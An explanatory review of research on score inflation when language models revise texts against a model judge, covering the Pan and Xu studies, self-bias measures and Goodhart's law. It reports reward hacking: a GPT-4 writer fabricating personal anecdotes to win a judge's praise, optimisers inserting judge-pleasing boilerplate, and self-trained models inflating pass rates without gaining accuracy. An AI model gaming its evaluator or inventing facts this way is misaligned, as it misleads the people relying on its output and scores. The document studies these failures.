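# Score inflation when language models revise their work against a model judge

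## How a model revises a text against a model's score

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can improve a text by revising it repeatedly. In each round, a model scores the current draft and lists its faults, and the model that wrote the draft revises it. Often one model does both jobs, and researchers then call the procedure iterative self-refinement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces its standard form to two systems from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. The model's scores tend to rise from round to round. Ratings by independent human readers tend to rise less, and in some experiments they stay flat or fall. Score inflation is the part of the rise in the model's score that the human ratings do not match, and researchers disagree about its cause.

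### Models, prompts and rubrics

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are set by training and do not change in ordinary use.

The prompt is the text a user or program gives the model. The context window is the maximum amount of text, prompt and answer combined, that the model can process at once. Nothing from an earlier exchange affects an answer unless a user or program puts it back into the window. A model scoring a fourth draft therefore has no access to the first three drafts or its own earlier scores unless the loop's designer supplies them.

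A rubric is a written list of scoring criteria. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one for college application essays, with scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and for the essay overall. Some criteria are much easier to apply than others. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a service in which a model works toward a rubric, recommends "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". A short program could check the price column, but no program can check whether an essay has depth, so the loop relies on a model's opinion for criteria of that kind.

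### The loop, step by step

The writer is the model or prompt role that produces and rewrites the text, and the judge is the model or prompt role that scores and criticises it. Round 0 is the text before any revision, which may come from a person or the writer.

1. The judge receives the current version and the rubric, and returns a score with written criticism.
2. The writer receives the current version and the criticism, usually along with the score, and returns a new version.
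3. The new version replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the judge finds that the text meets the rubric or has stopped improving.

Pan and colleagues include a sample run in which a model revises a student's story about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge's feedback was that the story needed deeper reflection on what the experience meant. The revising model added two sentences at the end about trust, motivation and leadership style, and the judge's score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

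Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, express a round as a formula. They study authors who revise scientific papers against reviews from a model:

s(i+1) = μ( s(i), f(M, ρ, s(i)) )

Here s(i) is the paper after i rounds, f(M, ρ, s(i)) is the review that model M writes of it under prompt ρ, and μ is the editing step, also a call to a model. The formula includes no human reader. The review is the only new information about quality in each round, so nothing prompts the editing model to fix a fault that the judge cannot detect.

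### Design choices

The judge in these loops can be the same model as the writer or a different one. Pan and colleagues and Hatzel and colleagues used one model for both roles, with a separate prompt for each. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Pride and Prejudice*, a study of translation, constrained writing and mathematics. A fresh copy of the writer with an empty context window is still the same model, because it has the same weights and whatever preferences training put into them.

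Designers also decide how much history the writer and the judge each see. Xu and colleagues supplied only the latest version or the latest feedback. Pan and colleagues supplied one or three earlier rounds and set the number separately for writer and judge, so the two had a shared context, meaning the same earlier drafts and feedback, in some runs but not in others. Among commercial tools, Anthropic's grader works in a separate context window so that the writer's choices along the way do not influence it. LangChain makes software for building agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, and its grader reads the transcript of the run. The choice of history can change the score even when the text stays the same. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested rated a fixed text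 lower when the prompt included a note with a low earlier score.

Pan and colleagues used two judges to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the revision loop. The online judge gives the feedback that guides the revision, and its context may include earlier rounds. The offline judge is the same model with the same rubric, but it scores one version without the history, and its score doesn't affect the revision. If only the online judge's scores rise, the cause is probably something in that judge's context other than the text. If both judges' scores rise while people's ratings do not, changes in the text itself are raising the model's scores.

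Some loops add an accept-if-better rule, which keeps a revision only when the judge scores it above the previous version. Xu and colleagues applied this rule. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), which describes a way to produce training data, uses a similar rule in which the judge must approve each revision and the loop ends when quality drops. The rule protects the text only from harmful revisions that the judge can recognise. It also prevents the score of the kept version from falling, so a rising curve of kept scores is partly a result of the rule itself.

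The number of revision rounds ranges from one to ten or more. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a model rewrite each paper once in response to an AI review.

| Loop | Judge | What the roles see | When a revision stands | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Same model as writer | One or three earlier rounds, set separately for each role | Always | 5 |
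| Xu and colleagues | Same model as writer | Latest version or feedback only | Only if the judge's score rises | Up to 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Same model as writer | Current version; the editor also sees its review | If a further model call finds the edit permissible | 10 |
| Anthropic | Separate grader | Grader has its own context window | Work continues until the rubric is met | 3 by default, 20 at most |

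### Score inflation and level bias

Let J(t) be the judge's mean score after t rounds, and H(t) the mean independent rating of the same versions on the same scale. An independent rating is a measure of quality that the loop does not use, such as ratings by people who see one version only. Score inflation after t rounds is

I(t) = (J(t) − J(0)) − (H(t) − H(0)),

the rise in the judge's score minus the rise in the independent rating. Level bias is the gap that already exists before any revision, J(0) − H(0).

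Suppose that over five rounds the judge's mean score rises from 6.0 to 8.5, while people's mean rating rises from 5.5 to 5.7. Level bias is the gap at the start, 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5. Inflation is the rise in the judge's score minus the rise in people's ratings, 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. Together they make up the final gap of 2.8 points.

A judge that is equally generous in every round produces no inflation. Suppose the judge in the example always scored the essays two points higher than people did. It would have given them 7.5 at the start and 7.7 at the end. Level bias would be 2.0, but inflation would be zero because the judge's ratings and people's ratings would both have risen by 0.2. A widening gap must therefore come from something that changes between rounds or that treats later versions differently from earlier ones.

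A judge that exaggerates differences is a harder case. If the judge's score rose two points for every point that people's ratings rose, a real improvement would produce some inflation just because the judge's scale was stretched. In the invented example, the scale would have to be stretched 12.5-fold (2.5 divided by 0.2), which is hard to believe. Exaggeration is a serious possibility when people's ratings rise substantially and the judge's rise somewhat more.

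Published figures show why the two quantities need separate names. Baumann and colleagues report that AI reviewers gave machine-learning papers mean scores of 7.3 (a GPT model) and 6.1 (Claude), against 4.3 from human reviewers. They call the AI scores inflated, but in the terms above, the differences of 3.0 and 1.8 points are level bias and don't measure what revision would add.

Xu and colleagues measured the gap between model and human scores for translations from Yoruba into English, before revision and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0. The gap grew from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4, and from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest gap at the start, but its gap grew the least, by about 2.3 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4 and 8.0 for Gemini. The scale may partly explain this, because a gap of 19.6 out of a possible 25 leaves little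 room for growth. A single graduate student gave the human scores, on 50 examples, so these figures are rough.

The independent rating is also imperfect, because human readers disagree a good deal. In the data of Hatzel and colleagues, the overall scores that different people gave the same paper correlated at only 0.264, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small change in H(t) may therefore be due to chance unless many people rate many texts.

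### Goodhart's law in a loop without training

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Hatzel and colleagues cite the better-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

A score that tracks quality well can stop doing so once writers try to raise it. Suppose good essays tend to contain vivid detail, and a judge has come to reward detail. The judge will do a decent job on ordinary essays, but a writer who learns what earns points can add detail to every sentence and raise the score whether or not the essay improves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) restates this principle for loops with a model judge and adds two conditions, that the signal must be learnable and that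 it must be easier to satisfy than the real objective. Both seem likely to hold for prose, because the judge explains its preferences in writing every round, and adding a reflective sentence is easier than having something to reflect on.

*Embedded Agency* describes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional kind occurs even if the judge's only flaw is imprecision, because choosing the highest of several imperfect scores favours texts whose scores happen to be too high. The extremal kind occurs when scores track quality for ordinary texts but not for unusual ones, so the results of mild optimisation don't show what stronger optimisation will do.

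Goodhart's law does not imply that the text must get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal and strong when doing so is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure no longer correlates with the goal but the goal keeps improving. Inflation can be positive in all three cases. An inflation figure of 2.3 could mean that people liked the text slightly better, as in the invented example, or that they liked it much less while the judge's score barely changed, so the change in H has to be reported with it.

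A revision loop can optimise a text without changing the model's weights, because the prompt changes every round. Each new prompt includes the judge's latest assessment, which influences the next version. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested a simple form of this. They gave a model a task and its own earlier answers, each with a number labelled "Reward", but no criticism. Answers improved as the record grew, and performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards. In one task, the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The model supplied its own rewards for this task and still found more correct solutions, as a program confirmed. Optimising against a model's own score can therefore produce real gains, at least where a right answer exists and is easy to recognise.

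Selection is another way to optimise with fixed weights. A program can draw several answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality typically rises and then falls as selection against an imperfect score gets stronger. An accept-if-better rule also selects by score, comparing two versions at a time, so a loop with this rule optimises through both the prompt and selection.

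### Where such loops are in use

Researchers already revise papers using model feedback on a large scale. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a Google tool that gave feedback on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, before the submission deadline of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 869 authors who answered a survey, 73.3% rated the feedback as very or mostly helpful, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments. People did the rewriting in this case, and running new experiments goes beyond polishing the text. However, the survey measured authors' satisfaction, not whether independent readers thought the papers had improved.

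Other systems use a judge to accept or reject generated content. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), a system that enriches structured representations of arguments, a reviewer model accepted 34.6% of the outputs at first and 91.3% within five rounds of revision. The developers compared final versions with rejected first versions and found the final version better in every pair, although they thought the reviewer was too strict several times. The acceptance rate measures only J, but the developers' comparison is some evidence about H, though weaker than ratings from people who see only one version.

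A third use is in agents that check their own work. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) described a judge that compared each proposed code change with the original instructions. Over several thousand sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself after about half of those vetoes. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described a loop of 5 to 15 rounds for designing web pages, in which one agent built the page and another graded it. The grades rose and then levelled off. Later versions tended to be better as a whole, but the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run over the last one.

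### Four accounts of the rise

There are four possible explanations for why a judge's scores rise during revision. The first is that the loop exploits the judge by finding changes that raise the score without the intended quality. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, and in their essay experiment people's ratings fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high. The second is that repeated self-feedback amplifies self-bias, the amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds that output's true quality. The third is that each rewrite moves the text toward a style that language models in general score highly, so even a judge with no part in the writing would give it a higher score. The fourth is that the rise is partly real, because revision does improve some texts, as the Self-Refine paper reported, and partly statistical, because a loop that keeps the highest-scoring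 version will also keep versions that the judge scored too high by chance.

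## The view that revision exploits the judge

Reward hacking usually refers to a failure in training. An algorithm adjusts a model's weights to raise a reward that measures the real goal imperfectly, and the model learns to earn the reward without achieving the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning among the common forms.

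In 2024, Jane Pan and colleagues argued that a model revising its work still optimises against an imperfect substitute for human judgment, even though its weights don't change. If they are right, the judge's scores should rise while people who apply the same criteria see no matching improvement. They call this gap between the judge's and people's ratings in-context reward hacking. The same year, Alexander Pan and colleagues used the term for loops with harmful side effects, such as tweets that became more engaging but also more toxic.

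### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on 23 personal essays that students wrote for college applications in 2019 or earlier, so a language model is unlikely to have helped write them. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both older OpenAI models, acted as both writer and judge for five rounds. Both roles received the rubric and two scored sample essays, and neither prompt disclosed that the other party was a model. The judge's prompt asked for suggestions even on a good essay, and the writer's prompt asked for real edits instead of a copy, so the instructions didn't allow for leaving a finished essay unchanged.

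Showing each role one or three earlier rounds gives four combinations. The researchers ran every essay once under each, for 92 runs per model.

The researchers hired 23 annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to provide the independent ratings. All were native English speakers who had a humanities background or taught the humanities, and all first rated trial essays of known high or low quality. Three randomly chosen annotators then rated each essay on the same rubric the models used. No annotator rated two versions from the same run, so none could reward a version for having changed.

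An annotator could still see versions of the same story from other runs. The runs with both models produced 920 revised essays from 23 stories. The average annotator rated about 120 of these essays, and so would have read each story around five times. This may have made the ratings noisier, but it should not have favoured early rounds over late ones, because the researchers shuffled all the essays first.

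### What happened to the scores

With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, so level bias was small. The online judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. The offline judge scored each version without the history, and its scores stayed close to the annotators' scores.

The judge and the annotators disagreed about depth, details and style. On these criteria, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first round, or saw the essay get worse in the last few. On conventions, meaning grammar and punctuation, both the judge's and the annotators' scores kept rising. It is hard to blame the gap on careless or hostile annotators, because they noticed improvement in the one criterion that has fairly definite right answers and disagreed with the judge on the three that call for taste.

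The size of the gap also depended on what the two roles could see:

| Earlier rounds the writer sees | Earlier rounds the judge sees | Gap between judge and annotators, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

A long history alone does not seem to produce the gap. The gap was clear in the setting with one round each but not in the two unequal settings, even though one role in each of those saw more history. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a context matters more than its length, and that a longer context makes the problem worse once the two roles share it.

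GPT-4 showed less inflation. Its scores exceeded the annotators' in the middle rounds, but the annotators' scores later began to rise, so the two never moved in opposite directions as they did with GPT-3.5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the evidence on whether stronger models avoid the problem comes mostly from later work.

### How much the numbers can bear

The curves for all four settings are based on the same 23 essays. Each essay received three human ratings per round, for a total of 69 per round in each setting. The researchers ran each essay only once per setting, at a fairly high sampling temperature (0.7, which makes the models' output more random), so the results mix the effect of the setting with chance variation between runs.

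This weakens the result about shared context most. A sample of 23 essays could easily miss a gap of moderate size, so a gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. Finding a significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another also doesn't establish that the two settings differ, which would require comparing them directly. The basic divergence for GPT-3.5 is better supported, since it appears in both settings with equal histories and on three of the four criteria.

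Compulsory editing could account for part of the fall in the annotators' scores, even if the model wasn't exploiting the judge. The prompts required edits in every round, including rounds where the essay may have needed none, and a person given the same instructions might also have spoiled a decent essay by the fifth attempt. But this doesn't explain why the judge's scores stayed high as the essays got worse.

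Pan and colleagues never paired two different models, so their experiment cannot show whether in-context reward hacking requires the writer and judge to be the same model. Later descriptions sometimes omit this limitation. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, states that in-context reward hacking arises in loops where one model both generates and judges. Alexander (2026) has since tested all 49 pairings of seven current models in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, though the outside graders were other models, not people.

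### A student's story, revised five times

The earlier story about the choral speaking team comes from a GPT-3.5 run in the study's appendix. Both roles saw three earlier rounds, which was the setting with the largest gap. In the story, a student leads a team whose members recite together, and most of them skip a practice. After reading a quotation on a bookmark, the student decides to inspire people instead of ordering them about. The student wins the team over with a week of shared lunches, and they finish in the top three of their district.

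In this run the judge scored originality as well as the four criteria in the rubric. Averaging its five item scores gives the following:

| Version | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | – |
| Draft 1 | 7.6 | Rewording throughout |
| Draft 2 | 8.6 | Opening reworded, two closing sentences added |
| Draft 3 | 8.0 | Nothing apparent |
| Draft 4 | 8.6 | Closing joke removed, two more general sentences added |
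| Draft 5 | 8.0 | Reflection moved to its own paragraph, one more sentence added |

The first revision included some ordinary tidying, and the judge raised its score for conventions from 7 to 9. The second revision is harder to justify. It changed the opening paragraph so that wind that had "howled loudly" now "howled relentlessly" and the heavy rain became torrential. The middle of the essay, where the events happen, did not change. The revision also added the two sentences about leadership mentioned earlier to the end. The judge raised its score for depth and gave one more point each for style, details and originality.

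The rubric gives some reason to doubt the new depth score of 9. It reserves 9 and 10 for convincing, original reflection that grows out of the occasion, and assigns 4 to 6 to reflection that only restates a belief in general terms. The student had already written that a leader should inspire rather than force, and the added sentences repeat the point in vaguer language.

The judge's feedback on draft 2 was all praise, although its prompt required a suggestion. The writer then returned what appears to be the same text, although its own prompt forbade copying. The judge repeated its praise word for word, added a paragraph asking how exactly the student had won the team's trust, and lowered the score for details from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. The average score fell by 0.6. Random variation could explain this, and so could the extra round of history in the judge's context window. The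 unexplained fall is more than half the size of the rise before it, so a single step in a single run proves very little, and the case for inflation has to rest on averages across runs.

Draft 4 did not include the specifics requested in the judge's feedback. The writer added another two general sentences, about empathy and belonging, and cut the student's closing joke ("Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" in the original). The judge still raised the score for details from 7 to 8 and the score for style from 8 to 9. In the rubric, a style score of 9 means that the reader senses the person behind the words, and the joke probably conveyed that better than anything else in the essay. The five rounds added five sentences about leadership but no new event, and the judge's feedback on draft 5 still included a request for details of the lunches.

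The appendix's other run, with GPT-4, shows a more serious way to satisfy a judge. The first draft was a rather preachy essay about happiness. When the judge asked for personal examples, the writer invented a lonely semester at college, relieved by a line from Seneca. Asked for more, it invented a best friend, a lawyer called Lisa. The judge praised the personal touch and gave all five items a 10. In a real application this would be fabrication. The judge had earlier drafts in its context window and could in principle have noticed that the memories appeared on request. An annotator reading only one version could not have noticed this, so human ratings collected in this way can also miss an exploit, and the true inflation for such an essay could be larger than measured.

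### Why the writer and the judge would err together

Pan and colleagues suggest that when one model is both writer and judge, it misreads the rubric in the same way in both roles. It overrates the same features, such as vivid detail or a reflective ending, so it adds them when writing and rewards them when judging, and the next round builds on the result. Over several rounds the essay moves toward what they call a shared adversarial example, a text that the model wrongly takes to be good in both roles.

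Wang and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect this. Any evaluator compresses many qualities into a few numbers, so a valid argument and a convincing fabrication may receive the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. They also describe models and evaluators that develop shared blind spots after repeatedly adjusting to each other. If one model both writes and judges the essays, the two roles would share blind spots from the start.

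*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives clear examples of a judge misvaluing code it has read. One program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, which the judge approvingly described as defensive. Telling such a judge to read more carefully would not help, because it misjudged code it had already read. A writer can also learn to trigger an error that always skews scores the same way.

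The shared-misreading hypothesis is plausible, but the essay experiment did not test it directly. The offline judge's agreement with the annotators also counts somewhat against it, for reasons related to whether the inflation is in the text.

Pan and colleagues suggest a second explanation for the effect of history. Only the instructions at the start of the prompt specify which role the model is playing. As the shared history grows, those instructions make up a smaller part of the model's input, and the two roles might become less distinct. This fits the finding that the gap was larger with three rounds than with one, but not the lack of a significant gap in the unequal settings, where only one role had a long history. The researchers call some of these trends counterintuitive, and with so few essays the pattern may not need a deep explanation.

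### The same failure in instructions, selections and weights

If loops exploit their judges, other systems that optimise against a model's score should do the same. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways to optimise against a score: training can change a model's weights, a program can select among the model's outputs, or a loop can change the text the model works from. The paper reports no new experiments with language models, but it provides a common measure for all three, which is how much the gap between the score and true quality grows. If human ratings stand in for true quality, this growth is the inflation I(t) defined earlier.

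The clearest case involving text comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, by the same author. An agent reviewed contract clauses and explained its verdicts, and a model judge compared each explanation with one from a human reviewer. Another model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores. The optimiser's instructions eventually made the agent begin every explanation with a set preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Nothing in the optimiser's earlier edits had indicated that the judge rewarded those terms.

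These figures call for caution because they come from single runs with one family of models, and the test sets of this type contained only 9 to 19 cases. In a set that small, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13. The paper also describes a judge of this kind failing a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the 23.1% baseline may have been too low. If so, level bias was negative and some of the rise corrected that error. The agent still gained its points by imitating the judge's wording, as the exploitation account predicts.

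The same system used a model to review each proposed change before applying it. In about fifty rounds, this reviewer approved six changes that then lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. When the reviewer rejected a change, the optimiser could try again up to three times with the earlier objections still in its context. The author acknowledges that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at persuading the reviewer. Every revision loop has this ambiguity, because the writer learns about both the text and the critic from the criticism. A bad instruction does more damage than a bad essay because it affects every later output.

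Two other papers report related behaviour. *PrefPO* (2026) describes "prompt hacking", in which optimised prompts game the scoring criteria and make responses worse in ways the score does not reflect. *COBALT* (2026) had models generate code over several attempts with feedback from test cases, some of them faulty, and found considerable in-context reward hacking even in the latest models it tested. The misleading feedback came from the faulty tests, so this failure can occur without a judge that shares the writer's misreadings.

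A natural hope is that small revisions can do only small damage. Wahi gives a precise version of this:

|I| ≤ M √(d/2)

Here I is the inflation, M is the width of the range of the judge's errors, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the system's possible outputs have moved from their starting values. Suppose the judge's errors run from one point too low to three points too high, so that M is 4. If d is 0.02, inflation cannot exceed 0.4 points. The number of edited words does not determine d, because one added line of instruction can change a model's output a great deal, while a long addition may hardly affect it.

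The effect on the judge's score depends on which way the output probabilities move, as well as how far. Wahi gives an example in which a system has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the judge wrongly gives one point to the second. Moving the probabilities from a third each to 70%, 15% and 15% is a large change (d = 0.280), but it lowers the judge's average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Moving them from a third each to 33%, 40% and 27% is a tiny change (d = 0.013), but it raises the average to 0.40.

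A slightly larger example, with five possible outputs and an initial true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, shows when a limit on editing helps. Wahi represents prompt changes as a restricted shift in the outputs' probabilities. When the judge overrated poor but rare outputs, true quality ended at 0.60 because the probabilities could not shift fully to those outputs. When the judge overrated a poor output that was already common, the same kind of shift lowered true quality to 0.04 while the judge's average score reached 0.87. Essay revision may be closer to the second case, since language models write general reflections on leadership very readily.

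The best evidence that the judge's score causes the inflation comes from training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned from its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems, without seeing the correct answers. The share of answers it passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. A control experiment used the same training method and data but rewarded a match with the correct answer. Accuracy then rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely moved. The judge's strictness also mattered. At the start, Qwen3-4B passed 65% of its own wrong answers, while another model, Llama-3.1-8B, passed 13%. The same training inflated Llama's scores less, as one would expect if inflation comes from errors that the judge accepts. Essay revision allows no equally clean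 control, because essays have no answer key that could replace the judge.

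## The view that models overrate their own work

Xu and colleagues trace score inflation to self-evaluation. They argue that a model scores its own output too highly even before revision begins, and that revision guided by those scores makes the error larger. They hoped to explain why some earlier studies found that self-feedback improves a model's work while others found that it makes the work worse.

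The exploitation account requires only that the judge have flaws the writer can exploit. The self-bias account also requires that the judge overrate its own work in particular. Most of the later evidence concerns whether judges do this.

### Two measures of self-bias

The first measure, bias, is the average difference between a model's scores for its own texts and their true quality:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − qᵢ)

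Here n is the number of texts, sᵢ is the model's score for text i, and qᵢ is the text's true quality. Suppose a model translates three sentences and scores its translations −5, −10 and 0, on a scale where 0 is perfect and errors subtract points. The true scores are −6, −12 and −6. The differences are 1, 2 and 6, so the bias is their average, 3.

At round 0, this quantity is the level bias defined earlier. Its growth after round 0 is score inflation.

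An average can also hide lopsided errors. A model that slightly underrates most of its texts and greatly overrates a few can have a bias of zero. The second measure, distance skewness, detects this. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences between the model's scores and true quality, then

dSkew = 1 − Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σ|dᵢ + dⱼ|

Both sums run over every ordered pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The top sum measures how far the differences lie from one another, and the bottom sum measures how far they lie from one another's negatives. If the model overrates and underrates by the same amounts equally often, the two sums are equal and the result is 0. If it overrates every text by the same amount, the top sum is 0 and the result is 1. For differences of 1, 2 and 6, the sums are 20 and 54, which gives 0.63.

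| Three differences | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Distance skewness doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating, so a model that underrated its texts by 1, 2 and 6 points would also get 0.63. For example, Gemini at first underrated its translations from Javanese, and its skewness fell in the early rounds and rose again once it began to overrate them. For most purposes, bias is the more informative measure.

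### Ten rounds on three tasks

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini and three open-weight models: LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. Each model translated 100 sentences into English from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. They avoided languages such as Chinese because the best models already translated them almost as well as people, which left little to improve.

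The second task was to write a sentence containing about 30 required words, such as "toddler", "plaster" and "cupcake". The third was to solve mathematics problems. Each task had 100 items. The published results for these two tasks cover only GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini.

The loop ran for up to ten rounds. Only the latest version or feedback was visible in each round, and a revision was accepted only if it scored better. For translation, the judge listed the errors it found, and the researchers calculated the score by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. A rising score therefore means the judge listed fewer or milder errors.

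This design rules out some explanations. The judge saw no earlier drafts, so it could not reward a translation for following its advice. Its prompt described it as an annotator of machine translation and didn't mention that the translation was its own.

Each task needed a stand-in for true quality:

- **Translation:** The researchers used BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a reference translation. They converted its scores to the 0 to −25 scale by matching percentiles, using 28,125 translations that had both a BLEURT score and a human one. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, but their level depends on how well those translations represent, say, Yoruba. BLEURT may also penalise an accurate translation that words things differently from the reference.
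- **Required words:** A program checked whether every word appeared in the sentence and gave 1 if so and 0 otherwise. This is reliable but strict, since "removing" does not contain the string "remove". A judge that accepts "removing" would seem biased under this test, though many people would agree with it.
- **Mathematics:** The researchers compared the final answer with an answer key. This is the most trustworthy of the three measures, although it ignores the quality of the reasoning.

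On translation, all six models overrated their own work on average, and their bias grew over the rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the other four, but the scores they gave their own translations rose while their BLEURT scores did not.

Revision did help with sentence writing. GPT-3.5-Turbo included all the required words in only about 2% of its first sentences, and in about 20% by the fifth round. Its bias was low at first, when many words were missing and easy to detect, and rose sharply around the fifth round. GPT-4 started at about 40% and showed more bias from the beginning, because it had trouble detecting the last few missing words.

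Bias also rose on the mathematics problems, even in a variant of the test where Xu and colleagues replaced the model's opinion with a vote. The model solved each problem ten more times, and the loop accepted the current answer if it matched the most common new answer and otherwise replaced it. The loop therefore settled on whichever answer the model gave most often, right or wrong. This vote involves no opinion about any text, so self-bias in the statistical sense can grow even when the model is not favouring its own writing.

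### A human check and four rats

The gap described earlier, between the models' scores and a graduate student's scores for 50 Yoruba translations, could have grown from either side. The average scores show which side moved:

| Model | Annotator's score, round 0 to 10 | Model's own score, round 0 to 10 | Bias, round 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 to −15.1 | −6.92 to −0.52 | 8.06 to 14.6 |
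| Gemini | −17.3 to −18.3 | −8.92 to −0.72 | 9.62 to 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 to −21.9 | −2.61 to −0.03 | 19.6 to 21.9 |

The annotator's scores barely changed, so nearly all the growth in bias came from changes in the models' own scores. By the tenth round, the models listed almost no errors in translations that still had several serious ones. Gemini's average scores at round 0 imply a bias of about 8.4, not the published 9.62. Using the lower figure would make its inflation larger.

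The annotator had a large advantage over the judge, comparing each translation with the English reference while the judge had only the Yoruba original. A model that reads Yoruba poorly would miss errors in anybody's translation, so a gap between its scores and the annotator's doesn't prove that it favours its own work. Xu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation from a side test on paraphrasing, in which GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations.

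One of their examples shows how the scores can separate. The Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 translated it and then revised it twice:

| Version | GPT-4's wording | Annotator | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| First revision | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 | 2 |
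| Second revision | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 | 11 |

Neither revision restored the animals' age or species, or the fact that they had recovered. GPT-4 mostly swapped synonyms, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". The last version means almost the same as the first, yet GPT-4 deducted 11 points from the first and none from the last.

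GPT-4 could evidently find errors in this sentence, since its first score matched the annotator's exactly. It also corrected them when a separate model with access to the reference pointed them out. But its judgment was inconsistent when the wording changed. Chance may also have contributed in this example, given the accept-if-better rule.

### More candidates and larger models

Bias also grew when models only picked among their own translations, without revising them. Xu and colleagues had three models produce several translations of each Yoruba sentence and pick the best by their own scores. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 14.1 with four, 19.8 with eight and 20.9 with 32. Since no translation can score above 0, the translations it picked from 32 candidates had an average true score of −20.9 or worse. DeepSeekMoE's bias rose from 14.8 to 18.5, and Mixtral's dipped from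 12.4 to 10.1 at four candidates before reaching 18.5.

The result is a warning for developers who train models on the outputs those models rate highest, but it is weaker evidence that models favour their own work. Any imprecise judge would produce some of this rise, whoever wrote the candidates, through the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A fair test would also have had each model choose among another model's translations.

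Larger model size seemed to limit the growth of bias. The researchers compared LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Yoruba. The largest model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the two smaller ones kept growing.

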